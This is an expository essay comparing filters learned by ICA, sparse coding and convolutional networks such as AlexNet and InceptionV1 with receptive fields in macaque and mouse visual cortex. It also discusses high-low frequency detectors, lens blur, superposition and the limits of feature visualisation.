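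Bell and Sejnowski took 17,595 patches of 12 by 12 pixels from four pictures of trees, leaves and similar scenes, and learned 144 filters using independent component analysis (ICA). Most were small and oriented. They measured how long-tailed the filters' outputs were by their kurtosis, which on their scale is zero for a bell curve and rises as the peak sharpens and the tails lengthen. The average kurtosis was 10.04 for the ICA filters, 3.74 for the principal components and 4.5 for the single-pixel filters.

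ICA and sparse coding agree partly because both methods favor sparse outputs. Sparse coding does this explicitly, while Bell and Sejnowski's ICA program does it by passing each output through an S-shaped curve, which they point out amounts to assuming long-tailed causes. Preprocessing also affects the results. Most of the ICA filters had high spatial frequencies, while Olshausen and Field's patterns covered a wide range of scales. When Bell and Sejnowski ran ICA on Olshausen's filtered images, it also produced patterns at several scales.

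*Independent component filters of natural images compared with simple cells* (1998) made the comparison between ICA filters and the brain quantitative, using published recordings from simple cells in macaque monkeys. Van Hateren and van der Schaaf photographed 4,212 scenes in woods, open country and towns with a calibrated digital camera, and ran ICA on many subsets, typically with 120,000 patches of 18 by 18 pixels per run.

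| Property | ICA filters against macaque simple cells |
|---|---|
| Width of the frequency band | Similar distribution (p > 0.26) |
| Range of orientations that drive the filter | Similar distribution (p > 0.18) |
| Length | Similar shape of distribution after rescaling (p > 0.68) |
| Ratio of length to width | Close match |
| Preferred spatial frequency | No match: filters cluster near the finest scale, cells spread widely |

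The high p-values mean only that the test did not detect a difference between the distributions. The test was also lenient, because van Hateren and van der Schaaf used the spread between runs as the uncertainty of the filters, and that spread was large. A set of mostly waterside pictures, with grass and reeds, gave noticeably different filters from a set taken inside a wood. In the early runs, about 30% of the filters had no orientation, and van Hateren and van der Schaaf left these out as artefacts of the pixel grid. In later runs they removed the finest detail first, and every filter was oriented.

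ICA's filters fail to match the preferred frequencies of simple cells partly because small filters each cover little area. A complete set needs many of them to tile a patch, so they outnumber the large ones. Bell and Sejnowski add that V1 samples images quite differently from a program that cuts out random squares, because the eyes move and the cortex is laid out as a map of the visual field. A better model might remove the mismatch, but for now ICA predicts the shape of simple cells' receptive fields much better than their range of scales.

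### AlexNet's first layer

The same filters appeared in a network with a quite different goal. In 2012 Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained AlexNet, a convolutional network, to choose the right label for an image out of 1,000. Its training did not reward sparse or independent outputs. AlexNet won that year's ImageNet competition, which led much of the computer vision field to adopt deep learning. Its first layer has 96 filters, each 11 pixels square, with separate weights for red, green and blue. After training, many were nearly colourless gratings at various angles and frequencies, and others were strongly coloured blobs and edges.

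The network was too large for one graphics processor, so Krizhevsky and colleagues divided it between two, with 48 of the filters on each, and let the halves exchange information only at certain layers. In every run, whatever the random starting weights, one processor ended up with mostly colourless filters and the other with mostly coloured ones. The hardware explains why there were two groups, but not why they differed in colour.

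A plausible reason comes from applying the two-pixel calculation to the red and green values of a single pixel. These values are also strongly correlated, because a shadow or a bright light changes both, so the principal components are again the sum, which is brightness, and the difference, which is a contrast between red and green. Brightness and colour are therefore nearly separate sources of information, and brightness varies far more. This is only an analogy, because AlexNet does not compute principal components. Human vision also carries brightness and colour differences in separate channels, but the resemblance is less significant because the camera's three colours were modelled on human cones.

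The small size of AlexNet's filters is also weak evidence of learning, because the engineers chose it. They limited each filter to a grid 11 pixels wide, while the input images are over 200 pixels wide. Training added the stripes, their orientation, and the way many of them fade out before they reach the edge of the grid.

### Scrambled images, other objectives and random weights

Scrambling the phases of a photograph keeps its power spectrum but destroys its edges, so scrambled photographs can be used to test whether learned features depend on edges. Olshausen and Field repeated their principal component analysis on noise with the same spectrum as natural scenes and got components that looked identical. The principal components of photographs therefore contain no information about edges. On theoretical grounds, ICA should not favor edge filters when trained on such noise, because the noise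 follows a bell curve in every direction and no filter's output has longer tails than any other's.

A second control tested whether the sparse-coding procedure would produce small oriented patterns from any set of images. Olshausen and Field built three sets of artificial images. Each image combined a few isolated pixels in the first set, a few gratings that filled the whole patch in the second, and a few Gabor functions in the third. In each case, the procedure learned the elements used to build the images. The preference for small oriented patterns therefore comes from the photographs rather than the objective.

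The untrained control is simple for the first layer, because the random starting weights look like static when displayed as a picture. Measurements of tuning need more care, since a random grid responds somewhat more to some gratings than to others by chance. A long-tailed output is also weak evidence that a filter has learned anything. Olshausen and Field's learned patterns gave coefficients with a kurtosis of 20, but random patterns gave 7, because the sparsity penalty pushes small coefficients towards zero whatever the patterns are.

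Changing the training objective makes little difference to the filters. Olshausen and Field tried three sparsity penalties and got similar results. Bell and Sejnowski list several other rules that also yield oriented filters, including one by Schmidhuber and colleagues that trains each unit to be hard to predict from the others. Training a network to classify images produces them too. All these methods are sensitive to higher-order structure and use natural images, and both conditions seem to be necessary.

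Together these controls are strong evidence that edge filters reflect a regularity of photographs. Van Hateren and van der Schaaf found similar frequency bandwidths with television frames, so the regularity does not depend on one camera or on scenes without people. The evidence about deep classifiers is less direct, because the controls with scrambled and artificial images used models with a single layer of patterns.

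### Small filters without a sparsity penalty

If nothing in AlexNet's training encouraged sparsity, something else must produce its edge filters. Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025), in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, analysed the simplest case they could find in which a network learns a local filter by itself. They used a task from earlier work by Ingrosso and Goldt. Each input is a row of numbers, joined end to end into a ring, in which neighbouring values are correlated. The correlations reach further in one class of inputs than in the other, and the network must tell the classes apart. Every unit receives the whole row, so the architecture doesn't force the filters to be small.

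Lufkin and colleagues derived an equation for how the weights w of a single unit change early in training:

(2/τ) dw/dt = φ(Σ₁w / √(wᵀΣ₁w)) − (Σ₀ + Σ₁)w,

with a remainder that vanishes for long rows. Here Σ₀ and Σ₁ are the covariances of the short-range and long-range classes, and τ sets the pace of learning. The second term mainly keeps the weights from growing too large. The function φ, which they call the amplifier, acts on each position separately and determines the filter's shape. If φ rises faster than a straight line, positions where the weights are already large grow faster than the rest, and the filter collapses into a single bump. If φ is straight or flattens off, the bump never forms.

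The shape of φ depends on how the individual input values are distributed. For a bell curve, φ is exactly straight, so only the covariances remain in the equation, and the calculation on the ring showed that these lead to waves. Values that cluster at two extremes, such as inputs that are always +1 or −1, have negative kurtosis and make φ rise faster than a straight line. Lufkin and colleagues predicted that sufficiently negative kurtosis would give local filters and sufficiently positive kurtosis would not, and simulations with two families of inputs confirmed this. In a run with inputs of +1 and −1, the bump's position in the simulated unit exactly matched its position according to the equation for 26 of 28 random starts.

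A long-tailed signal inside the unit is not enough to produce a local filter under this kind of learning, though earlier work had treated it as a sign that one would emerge. Lufkin and colleagues trained the unit on data whose weighted sum has infinite kurtosis, and the filter still became a wave stretching over the whole row.

The analysis also distinguishes between two explanations that had seemed to agree. ICA learned local filters from inputs with strongly positive kurtosis, but the networks did not. ICA needs only inputs that depart from the bell curve in either direction, while ordinary training in this model needs a particular kind of departure. Lufkin and colleagues suggest testing this difference next on natural images.

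Their result shows that local filters can form without any pressure towards efficiency, in a network and perhaps in a brain. It does not yet explain edge filters, because the inputs are highly idealised and the learned filters are small but not oriented. Networks with ten units mostly behaved as the equation for one unit predicts, but when the second layer could also learn, some filters stayed spread out.

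### Does the match show what V1 optimises?

Many objectives lead to similar filters, so the filters' resemblance to simple cells cannot show which objective the brain pursues, if any. Olshausen and Field expected that other algorithms could produce similar results. Bell and Sejnowski conceded that their learning rule is hard to imagine in cortex, because each connection would need information from distant ones. ICA is also a linear model with fixed filters, whereas real simple cells adjust to contrast and adapt to recent stimuli.

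A further difficulty for efficient coding is that edge filters may not remove much more redundancy than other linear filters. *Factorial coding of natural images* examines how effectively linear filters remove higher-order dependencies. In 2009, Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge found that ICA filters reduced redundancy only slightly more than principal components did. If the gain is that small, redundancy reduction is a weak reason for V1 to have oriented cells, even though it predicts their shape.

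Defenders of sparse coding can reply that a good theory should predict more than the shape of a filter. In *Toward a mechanistic understanding of inference in visual cortex and diffusion models*, Yun, Belsten and colleagues (2026) call the assumption that the coefficients are independent a severe limitation, since edges in photographs tend to continue into other edges. They add a term, ½zᵀMz, to the quantity that sparse coding minimizes, where z is the list of coefficients and M is a table of interactions between every pair of them. A negative entry in M lowers this quantity when two patterns are active together. They then train the whole model to remove noise from natural images.

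The patterns still resembled Gabor functions. The table developed strong self-inhibition and strong excitatory links between units at different places whose orientations lie roughly along a common line. Anatomists have described similar horizontal connections between cells in the upper layers of V1. Yun and colleagues included the table because they knew of those connections, so its presence proves nothing, but its values were learned from images. Those values give sparse coding some support that more sets of edge filters would not, though they again match something physiologists already knew.

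### Cells in V1 that are not Gabor-like

Another objection is that Gabor functions were the wrong target, because many V1 cells don't resemble them at all. Wu, Rockwell and colleagues (2021), in *Complexity and Diversity in Sparse Code Priors Improve Receptive Field Characterization*, analysed recordings from two awake macaques that had viewed thousands of black-and-white patterns, including bars, curves, corners and crosses. They counted a cell as orientation-tuned if any single bar or edge produced more than half of its strongest response. Even by that generous standard, about 40% of the cells in the upper layer of V1 were not orientation-tuned and responded strongly only to more complex patterns.

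Ecker, Sinz and colleagues (2018), in *A Rotation-Equivariant Convolutional Neural Network Model of Primary Visual Cortex*, recorded 6,005 V1 neurons in one mouse while it viewed ImageNet photographs. They fitted a network that describes all of these cells with 16 features, each available at eight orientations, and synthesised the image that should drive each cell most. Some of the features looked like Gabor functions, but many had a centre and an opposing surround, often shaped like a crescent. The model's predictions correlated with the measured responses at only 0.47, so the synthesised images are less certain evidence than a direct test with the same stimuli would be. Mouse V1 also contains cells tuned to boundaries between fine and coarse detail, and the Gabor description fits these no better.

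Wu and colleagues argue that sparse coding can also explain the complex cells. A model with no more patterns than pixels learns mostly Gabor functions. An overcomplete model, which has many more patterns than pixels, has room for specialised patterns, and it learns corners, curves, crosses and centre-surround spots. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997) had already considered overcompleteness as a strategy for V1, which has far more cells than incoming fibres.

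To test the idea, Wu and colleagues trained a convolutional form of sparse coding on natural scenes and used 24 of the learned patterns as the fixed first layer of networks that predict each cell's responses. A second set of networks used 24 Gabor functions instead. The correlation between predicted and measured responses was higher with the learned patterns than with the Gabor functions, at 0.418 against 0.362 in one monkey and 0.550 against 0.483 in the other. The advantage was larger among cells that preferred complex patterns (0.408 against 0.319 and 0.488 against 0.387) and smaller among orientation-tuned cells (0.424 against 0.389 and 0.588 against 0.544).

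This is a good reply to the objection that sparse coding predicts only Gabor functions. But it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from natural scenes and how much from variety, because hand-drawn corners and curves might have done as well. It also makes the theory harder to refute. If sparse coding gives Gabor functions with a small number of patterns and corners and curves with a large number, it can fit either kind of cell after the fact. A stricter test would fix the number of patterns from anatomy and then predict what proportion of V1 cells prefer each shape.

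## Detectors of high-to-low frequency boundaries in a network and in mouse cortex

The edge filters matched something physiologists already knew. Olah and colleagues proposed a more promising candidate for a discovery: units that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth content on the other. Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021) described these units in full in *High-Low Frequency Detectors* and wrote that they would not have expected such a feature in advance. Five years later, neuroscientists reported cells with a similar preference in the primary visual cortex of mice.

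### Fifteen units in InceptionV1

Schubert and colleagues found the units while examining the early layers of InceptionV1. All fifteen are in one layer of 256 units, about a third of the way through the network. They first investigated what the units respond to using feature visualisation, which synthesises an image that drives a chosen unit as strongly as possible. The program starts from random noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the unit's response, adjusts every pixel to increase that response, and repeats. Any pattern in the final image is there because it strengthened the unit's response.

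The images for these units all had a dense, fine pattern on one side and a smooth one on the other. A unit might also respond to a second pattern that a single image doesn't show, because the program produces whichever pattern it reaches first. The researchers therefore also synthesised several images at once for the same unit and rewarded differences among them. The details varied, but the contrast between fine and smooth remained.

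Schubert and colleagues then searched the training photographs for the crops that most strongly activated one of the units. These included the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head, the latticework of a microphone and the rubber dots on a laptop's pointing stick, all in front of blurred backgrounds. Other crops, such as the brushed metal of an MP3 player next to its shiny screen or the text of a watermark, had no blurred background. The units can also respond to a change of texture within a single object, so the researchers do not regard them as boundary detectors.

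Photographs of feathers can't show whether the unit responds to feathers or to fine detail in general. To find out, the researchers drew artificial images with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other, and varied the angle of the dividing line and the ratio of the two patterns' frequencies. Each unit responded over a limited range of angles, and together the units covered the full circle.

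### How the weights produce the response

A network could build such a detector by combining inputs that already respond to a texture boundary at a particular angle, or by taking inputs with no preferred direction and weighting them differently on the two sides of the boundary. The weights in InceptionV1 suggest the second design, since the strongest inputs to every detector came from the same two groups of units in the preceding layer, one responding to fine textures and the other to smooth ones.

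Schubert and colleagues checked this grouping with non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table of numbers as a sum of a few simple products. Let W_k(c, p) be the weight to detector k from unit c at position p. With two factors, the approximation is

W_k(c, p) ≈ H(c) · S_k(p) + L(c) · T_k(p).

The nonnegative lists H and L show how much each input unit belongs to each group. The maps S_k and T_k show where each group excites or inhibits the detector. Although the procedure doesn't refer to spatial frequency, one list picked out units for fine texture and the other picked out units for smooth content. When the researchers showed the network single-frequency patterns at many angles, each group's response depended on the frequency and hardly at all on the angle.

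The two maps are close to mirror images: where fine texture excites the detector, smooth content inhibits it. If all the weights had the same size, the input to a detector that prefers fine texture on the left would be

(h_left − h_right) − (l_left − l_right),

where h and l are the responses of the fine and smooth groups on each side. For a uniform texture, both brackets are zero, however fine or coarse the texture is. A boundary facing the wrong way makes the sum negative, and the network turns negative sums into zero. This explains why the detector responds to a change in texture, and only in one direction.

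The factorisation probably works so cleanly in InceptionV1 partly because a bottleneck in the architecture reduces the preceding layer's output to a small number of channels before it reaches the detectors. But Schubert and colleagues recovered similar factors in networks without this bottleneck.

In the next layer, the detectors contribute most to units that respond to boundaries. Of the 20 units with the largest overall weights from the detectors, eight help detect various kinds of boundaries. One that responds to vertical boundaries receives positive weights from both left-facing and right-facing detectors, so it responds regardless of which side has the finer texture. It also receives input from units that detect edges, colour contrasts and the ends of lines. Other units receive negative weights from the detectors at places where an object should continue without a break.

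Schubert and colleagues found similar units in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, always between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. This is good evidence that the feature does not depend on one architecture, but weaker evidence about the world, because these networks learned from the same kind of photographs. The comparison also consists of pictures of units chosen for their similarity, with no estimate of how often unrelated units would look as much alike. They do not report an untrained network as a control, although random weights would be unlikely to form the same two groups in fifteen units.

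### A digital twin of mouse cortex

In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) studied which changes to an image leave a neuron's response intact. They were not looking for this feature. Finding the one image that excites a neuron most doesn't show which changes leave its response intact, and there are far too many possible images to show a mouse. They therefore trained a network, which neuroscientists call a digital twin, to predict the neurons' responses, and used it to search for images.

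On the first day, awake mice saw 5,100 greyscale photographs from ImageNet for half a second each, while a microscope recorded the activity of thousands of V1 neurons from changes in fluorescence. The researchers showed 100 of the photographs ten times each to measure how much each neuron's response to the same image varied. Overnight they trained convolutional networks on the recordings, with corrections for eye movements, running and pupil size.

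A model cannot predict random variation in a neuron's response, so the researchers divided the correlation between predicted and measured responses by the highest correlation the noise allowed:

CC_norm = CC_abs / CC_max.

For example, if noise limits the correlation to 0.8 and the model reaches 0.6, the normalised correlation is 0.75. The median was 0.71 over 33,714 neurons from 14 mice, comparable to the best existing models of mouse V1. Squaring 0.71 gives about 0.5, so for a typical neuron the model captured roughly half of the variation not due to noise.

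The researchers first synthesised the image that drove each modelled neuron most. Starting from that image, they then produced 20 images that all drove the neuron strongly but differed from each other as much as possible. The program minimised

L = (1/20) Σᵢ max(0.85 − rᵢ/r_best, 0) − λ min d(Iᵢ, Iⱼ),

where rᵢ is the predicted response to image Iᵢ, r_best the predicted response to the best image, and d the distance between two images in pixel values. The first term penalises any image that produces less than 85% of the best response. The second rewards distance between the two most similar images in the set, which stops the program from producing several near-copies.

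For some neurons the 20 images were almost identical, as expected of simple cells. For a small group, the stripes changed position between images but kept the same angle and spacing, which is typical of complex cells, the other classic type in V1. Many neurons fitted neither description. One part of their receptive field had to contain a fixed pattern, while the other could contain almost any crop from a particular texture. Ding and colleagues call these cells bipartite.

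On the second day the researchers showed the mice the synthetic images and recorded from the same neurons. Across 500 neurons in eight mice, the varied images produced on average 75% of the response to the best image, compared with the 85% the model predicted. Images that were closer to the best image in pixel values, but not optimised to drive the neuron, produced much weaker responses. Random alterations of the best image produced 55% of the response to the varied images, and patches of natural photographs produced 63%.

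A similar test supported the two-part structure. One set of images filled the whole receptive field with crops of a texture, and another kept the fixed part and filled only the variable part. The living neurons responded to the full textures at 31% of their response to the original varied images, and to the two-part images at 86%. The variable part appears to matter more. Blanking it out of the best image reduced the response to 33%, while blanking out the fixed part reduced it only to 74%, although the masks left some of the blanked area visible.

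Ding and colleagues also ruled out several less interesting explanations. The structure did not follow the usual arrangement of a centre with an opposing surround. It appeared in both electrode and fluorescence recordings, and in models trained only on trials with little eye movement. When they applied the same procedure to simulated simple and complex cells, it recovered simple and complex cells.

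### What the mouse cells prefer

In about three-quarters of the neurons, the variable part preferred finer patterns than the fixed part, and in fewer than 5% it preferred coarser ones. Ding and colleagues therefore suspected that the cells respond to boundaries between objects that differ in spatial frequency, much as the units in InceptionV1 do.

They tested the idea on 11,788 photographs of birds whose outlines people had marked. For 51% of neurons, the crops that most strongly activated the modelled neuron lined up better with its two parts than random crops did, with the bird in the variable part and the background in the fixed part. For 5%, they lined up worse. The researchers then kept the outlines but replaced the birds and backgrounds with gratings. They made equal numbers of images with a uniform grating, a change of frequency at the outline, a change of orientation there, and both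 changes.

| Type of grating image | Modelled V1 neurons preferring it |
|---|---|
| Boundary with a change of frequency only | 39.2% |
| Boundary with a change of orientation only | 21.6% |
| Boundary with both changes | 38.3% |
| No boundary | 0.9% |

If the neurons had no preference, each type would rank first about a quarter of the time. The preference for boundaries is very strong, and the extra preference for frequency over orientation is moderate. Most of the simulated simple and complex cells preferred a single grating, so the procedure alone does not explain the boundary preference.

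Unlike the tests of the two-part structure, these frequency tests took place only in the model, and the mice were never shown the grating boundaries. A further analysis in the model varied the frequency content of each part separately and found only weak effects, with a median correlation between frequency and response of 0.09 in the variable part and −0.14 in the fixed part. In *How mice see* (2026), a University of Göttingen press release about the study, Alexander Ecker, one of the researchers, said that the predicted images "are not fantasies of our AI model" because experiments in mice had confirmed them. He is right about the synthesised images, but the preference for frequency boundaries still needs a direct test.

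### How closely the findings match

Ding and colleagues mention the network units only in their paper's discussion section. They write that the property of the mouse cells "closely parallels" the high-low frequency detectors, and suggest that two-part receptive fields with a frequency difference "may be a common feature" of biological and artificial vision. The abstract of Ding, Tran and colleagues' 2025 preprint, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex*, proposed more boldly that universal visual representations govern both kinds of system, but the published abstract omits this claim.

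The paper gives no sign that the network finding guided the experiments. Its explanation for testing frequency boundaries starts from the images synthesised for the mouse neurons. The technique for producing varied images did come from research on artificial networks, namely earlier work by Cadena and colleagues on visualising network features. The network feature was found first, but it apparently did not lead to the mouse finding, which makes the order of the discoveries less impressive. However, the mouse researchers were not looking for a match, so wishful thinking is a less likely explanation of the resemblance.

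The resemblance is also partial. A detector in InceptionV1 combines general responses to fine and smooth content and treats its two sides almost symmetrically, whereas a bipartite cell needs a particular texture on one side and a particular pattern in a fixed position on the other. Substituting textures optimised for other neurons reduced the bipartite cells' responses to 74%, and replacing the fixed pattern with random natural patches reduced them to 55%.

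Schubert and colleagues could inspect every weight on the inputs to their detectors. Ding and colleagues used a reconstruction of one mouse's cortex in which researchers had traced the connections between neurons under an electron microscope. Neurons tended to respond to a wider variety of images than the neurons that sent them input, but the increase was only slightly larger for connected pairs than for neighbours that could have connected and hadn't (0.16 against 0.14 on the researchers' scale). This is some evidence that V1 builds up this tolerance in steps, but it does not show whether bipartite cells combine separate fine and smooth inputs, as the network does.

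Vision scientists already knew about this cue, although the people who studied InceptionV1 didn't expect it. Ding and colleagues cite a 1986 study by Klymenko and Weisstein, which found that differences in spatial frequency can determine which region of an image people see as the object, often the one with the finer pattern. Someone who knew that study might have predicted the network units. The match between the network and mouse cortex is still better evidence than one picked out afterwards from thousands of units, because Schubert and colleagues described the feature before the mouse study appeared.

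### Could camera lenses explain it?

Many of the photographs that most strongly activated the InceptionV1 units had a sharp subject in front of a blurred background. The blur comes from the lens and the photographer, not from the surfaces in the scene. If the units formed mainly because of this blur, they reveal more about photography than about objects.

A simple calculation shows how much blur a camera adds. A lens with an aperture of diameter A, focused at distance s, spreads a point at distance d into a disc with an angular width, in radians, of about

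β = A · |1/s − 1/d|.

An ordinary 50 mm lens with its aperture open to 25 mm, focused on a subject 2 metres away, gives β = 0.025 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.01 radians, or about 0.6 degrees, for a background at 10 metres. The photograph covers about 40 degrees, so each background point becomes a disc about 1.4% as wide as the picture, or 3 of the 224 pixels across an InceptionV1 input, which is enough to remove the finest detail. A person standing in the same place with a 4 mm pupil would see a disc less than a sixth as wide. In a close-up of an insect 30 centimetres away, the camera's disc is about eight times as wide as in the first example.

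Web photographs therefore contain many more sharp boundaries between fine and blurred content than a person sees, and learning to detect these boundaries would help a network trained on such photographs. Other studies confirm that the frequency content of training images affects what a network responds to. *Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs* (Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues, 2022) attributes networks' sensitivity to low frequencies to the concentration of power at low and middle frequencies in natural images. In *Emergent Properties of Foveated Perceptual Systems* (2020), networks trained on blurred images relied on low frequencies, though some still learned fine Gabor filters in the first layer. Neither result concerns the high-low frequency detectors, but together they make it more plausible that lens blur could shape such a feature.

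The obvious control is to train the same network on images with everything in focus, but Schubert and colleagues did not do this. They compared datasets only by looking at a version of AlexNet trained on Places, a collection of scenes, where they found a few candidate detectors. Photographs of rooms and landscapes usually keep more of the scene in focus than close-ups of birds do, so this is slight evidence against the lens explanation. But Places also contains photographs with blurred backgrounds, and the researchers describe the units only as approximate matches. A cleaner test would be to train the network on computer-rendered scenes with and without lens blur, keeping the objects, textures and lighting the same. If the detectors appeared only when the training images contained blur, lenses would be the cause.

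The mouse results help only somewhat here, because ImageNet supplied both the network's training data and the photographs shown to the mice, so the two studies are not fully independent. But the mice saw these photographs only briefly, as young adults, so the photographs are very unlikely to have created their cells' preferences. Blur from the mouse's eye is also an unlikely cause. With a pupil about a millimetre wide, an eye focused at 10 centimetres would spread a point a metre away over about half a degree, which is less than mice can resolve, since they cannot make out stripes much narrower than a degree each.

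Replacing birds and backgrounds with gratings removed photographic blur from the test images, but blur could still have distorted the digital twin, which learned about the neurons only from their responses to photographs. The size of the distortion depends on scale, because patterns that are fine for a mouse are coarse for a person. Ding and colleagues' high-frequency gratings repeated every 6 to 16 degrees. On their screen, about 124 degrees wide by their figures, the blur from the first camera example would span 1.8 degrees and reduce the contrast of the finest gratings by only about a tenth. The blur from the close-up would remove most of the contrast of all of them. The bird photographs have the same problem, since bird photographers tend to use long lenses that blur the background.

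The evidence suggests that differences in spatial frequency are a useful cue to boundaries outside photography, at least for mice and probably for people. InceptionV1 may have learned its detectors for a different reason. Mice could have evolved the preference among grass and fur, while the network learned a similar one from the blur produced by camera lenses. An independent check would be to compare how often texture changes from fine to coarse at the edges of objects and inside them, in scenes photographed entirely in focus.

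### Units that respond to several things

The argument so far assumes that the researchers described the units correctly. This would be wrong if, for example, they named a unit after its most obvious preference when it has several. Researchers call units with several preferences polysemantic, such as the unit that responds to cat faces, cat legs and car fronts. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of research on how networks work internally, lists polysemantic units as a difficulty for treating features as a network's basic parts.

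Olah and colleagues suspected that a layer packs in more features than it has units. This idea, known as superposition, is now the leading explanation. Suppose a layer has four units and each feature activates a different pair of them. There are six possible pairs, so the four units can represent six features. A unit in the next layer can detect the feature assigned to units 1 and 2 by adding their responses and subtracting 1. It gives 1 when that feature is present and zero when any other feature appears alone. Each of the four units responds to three features that may have nothing in common. The scheme fails when the features assigned to units 1 and 3 and to units 2 and 4 appear together, because all four units are then active and all six features seem to be present. It works well only for features that rarely occur together, such as cat legs and car fronts.

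If this explanation is right, researchers should often look for features in combinations of units rather than in single units. Sparse autoencoders do this by applying much the same idea as sparse coding to a layer's activity instead of to pixels. In 2024 Gorton applied them to the early layers of InceptionV1, split some polysemantic units into simpler features and found curve detectors that studies of single units had missed. The high-low frequency detectors seem to be an easier case. Schubert and colleagues looked for other preferences by rewarding variety among the synthesised images and found none, though they could have missed a weak one.

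### When synthesised images mislead

A more basic weakness of feature visualisation is that it can be manipulated. In 2023, Geirhos and colleagues showed how to alter a network so that a unit's visualisation displays any chosen picture while the unit responds to ordinary photographs as before. They did this by adding a circuit that reacts differently to synthetic images. In 2024, Bareeva and colleagues steered visualisations towards a chosen picture by changing only the network's existing weights.

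These networks were deliberately manipulated, unlike InceptionV1. But Geirhos and colleagues also studied unaltered networks and found that synthetic images produce very different activity from photographs in much of the network, even when both activate the same final unit. They also proved that a visualisation can guarantee a correct prediction of a unit's behaviour only if one already knows that the unit computes something very simple. The image that activates a unit most strongly is a single extreme case and need not resemble the unit's usual inputs.

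Photographs can be a better guide than synthetic images to how a unit responds to ordinary images. In 2021, Borowski and colleagues showed people examples of what activated a unit strongly or weakly and asked them to pick which of two new photographs activated it more. People were right 82% of the time with synthetic examples and 92% of the time with photographs. Guessing would give 50%, so the synthetic examples also helped.

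The mouse study shows how unusual synthesised images can be. Ding and colleagues searched 41 million crops from photographs and found that only 0.006% were predicted to drive a neuron to 85% of its best response. Those crops looked much like the synthesised images but were less varied, which suggests that the synthesis had exaggerated a real preference. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* reports that many neurons in the visual cortex of macaques and mice respond along a scale from a feature that suppresses them to a different feature that excites them. An image that maximises the response therefore misses the suppressing feature.

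The best reply to these criticisms is that the case for the InceptionV1 detectors does not depend on synthesised images. The artificial patterns and the weights support the same description, and the weights show what suppresses the units as well as what excites them. The units also respond in the same way to photographs from the training set.

### Features with convenient names

Olah (2023) warns in *Interpretability Dreams* that researchers will usually find evidence for a plausible guess about a network, even if the guess is wrong. In his example, a weighted sum of the units for snouts, fur and eyes already predicts dog heads very well in the layer just before a dog-head detector appears, so a researcher looking for a dog-head feature will seem to find one a layer too early.

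Olah's remedy is to examine the weights, because one can work out whether a claim about a small enough circuit is true. This is a good way to test a proposed description, but it does less to correct for how researchers choose what to describe. They are more likely to publish a unit they can name, so the published features may make the network look tidier than it is.

Schubert and colleagues also worried that their methods might work only for intuitive features such as curves. Their detectors are a useful counterexample, since nobody had named the feature before seeing the units. But they are only fifteen of the layer's 256 units, and the pattern they detect, fine detail on one side and smoothness on the other, is still easy to describe. A fairer test would pick units from the layer at random and have two groups of researchers describe them independently from the same evidence. It would then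 count how often the descriptions agree and correctly predict the units' responses to new photographs.

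## Human biases and illusions that appear in trained networks

Researchers can avoid the problem of naming features by comparing a network's mistakes with people's. Agreement on correct answers is weak evidence that the two work alike, since a person and a network may both recognise a dog simply because the picture shows one. Shared mistakes are stronger evidence. If both judge one of two identical grey patches in a picture to be lighter, the cause must lie in the two observers or in something they have both adapted to, because the patches don't differ. This argument works only if nobody fitted the network to human judgments, because a fitted network would reproduce human mistakes too.

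### Predicting human sensitivity from photographs alone

The idea that people have adapted to natural images can be tested without a network. *Variance predicts salience in central sensory processing* (Hermundstad, Briguglio and colleagues, 2014) measured which local patterns vary most across patches of natural scenes, then tested whether people are most sensitive to those patterns.

They took 724 photographs, shrank them, cut them into patches and removed the average correlations between pixels. They then turned the brighter half of the pixels in each patch white and the rest black, and examined each patch through a window of two by two pixels. If white counts as +1 and black as −1, the correlation between two neighbours is the average of their product:

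β = P(same colour) − P(different colours).

If neighbours match 70% of the time, β is 0.4. Nine such numbers describe a patch: four for pairs of pixels (horizontal, vertical and the two diagonals), four for groups of three, and one for all four pixels in the window.

Across patches, the horizontal and vertical pairs varied most, followed by the diagonal pairs, the group of four, and the groups of three. White noise processed the same way varied much less and showed no such ranking, so the processing didn't create the ranking. A second collection of photographs gave similar results.

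Four people then looked at artificial black-and-white textures for 120 milliseconds at a time. Each texture had one of these correlations at a controlled strength, and the observers had to find a patch of texture against random noise, or a patch of noise against texture. Each observer made 47,520 judgments. The more a correlation varied in photographs, the more sensitive the observers were to it.

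Hermundstad and colleagues measured the match by treating the two sets of values as vectors and calculating the cosine of the angle between them, which was between 0.987 and 0.999. Almost any match looks good on this measure. The lists (3, 2, 1) and (1, 1, 1) have a cosine of 0.93, although the values in the second are all equal. The shuffling tests are more convincing, since a match this close would arise by chance at most three times in 10,000. The photographs also predicted how sensitivity to one correlation changes when another is present, with an overall scale as the only adjustable number.

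The result is good evidence that human vision is matched to a regularity of natural images. It is weaker evidence for efficient coding, because that theory can also predict the opposite. The optic nerve has limited capacity, so an efficient eye should turn down the signals that vary most. Hermundstad and colleagues argue that the cortex is limited instead by having to estimate each pattern from a small sample of the image, and so should devote most resources to the signals that vary most. This is plausible, but the theory makes no prediction until we know which limit applies.

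The study also can't show what causes the match. To investigate that, researchers can retrain networks on altered images.

### Horizontal and vertical lines

People notice a small change in a line's angle more easily when the line is nearly horizontal or vertical than when it is diagonal. Researchers call this the oblique effect, and have also found it in cats, octopuses and goldfish. A common explanation is that the world contains more horizontal and vertical contours than diagonal ones. Girshick, Landy and Simoncelli estimated from people's judgments which orientations each observer expected. Every observer's expectations peaked near horizontal and vertical, which were also the most common orientations in van Hateren and van der Schaaf's photographs.

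The effect could also come from anatomy. Henderson and Serences (2021), in *Biased orientation representations can be explained by experience with nonuniform training set statistics*, separated the two explanations in VGG-16, a convolutional network that names objects. For each unit they calculated the Fisher information, which measures how well the unit's response distinguishes an orientation θ from its neighbours:

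FI(θ) = f′(θ)² / v(θ).

Here f′ is the slope of the unit's average response as the orientation changes, and v is the variance of its response to different images at the same orientation. A steep slope and a small variance make small changes easy to detect. One version of efficient coding predicts that a layer's total information about an orientation is proportional to the square of how common that orientation is. If vertical contours were twice as common as diagonal ones, the layer would have four times as much information about them. The smallest detectable change is proportional to 1/√FI, so it would be half as large for vertical contours.

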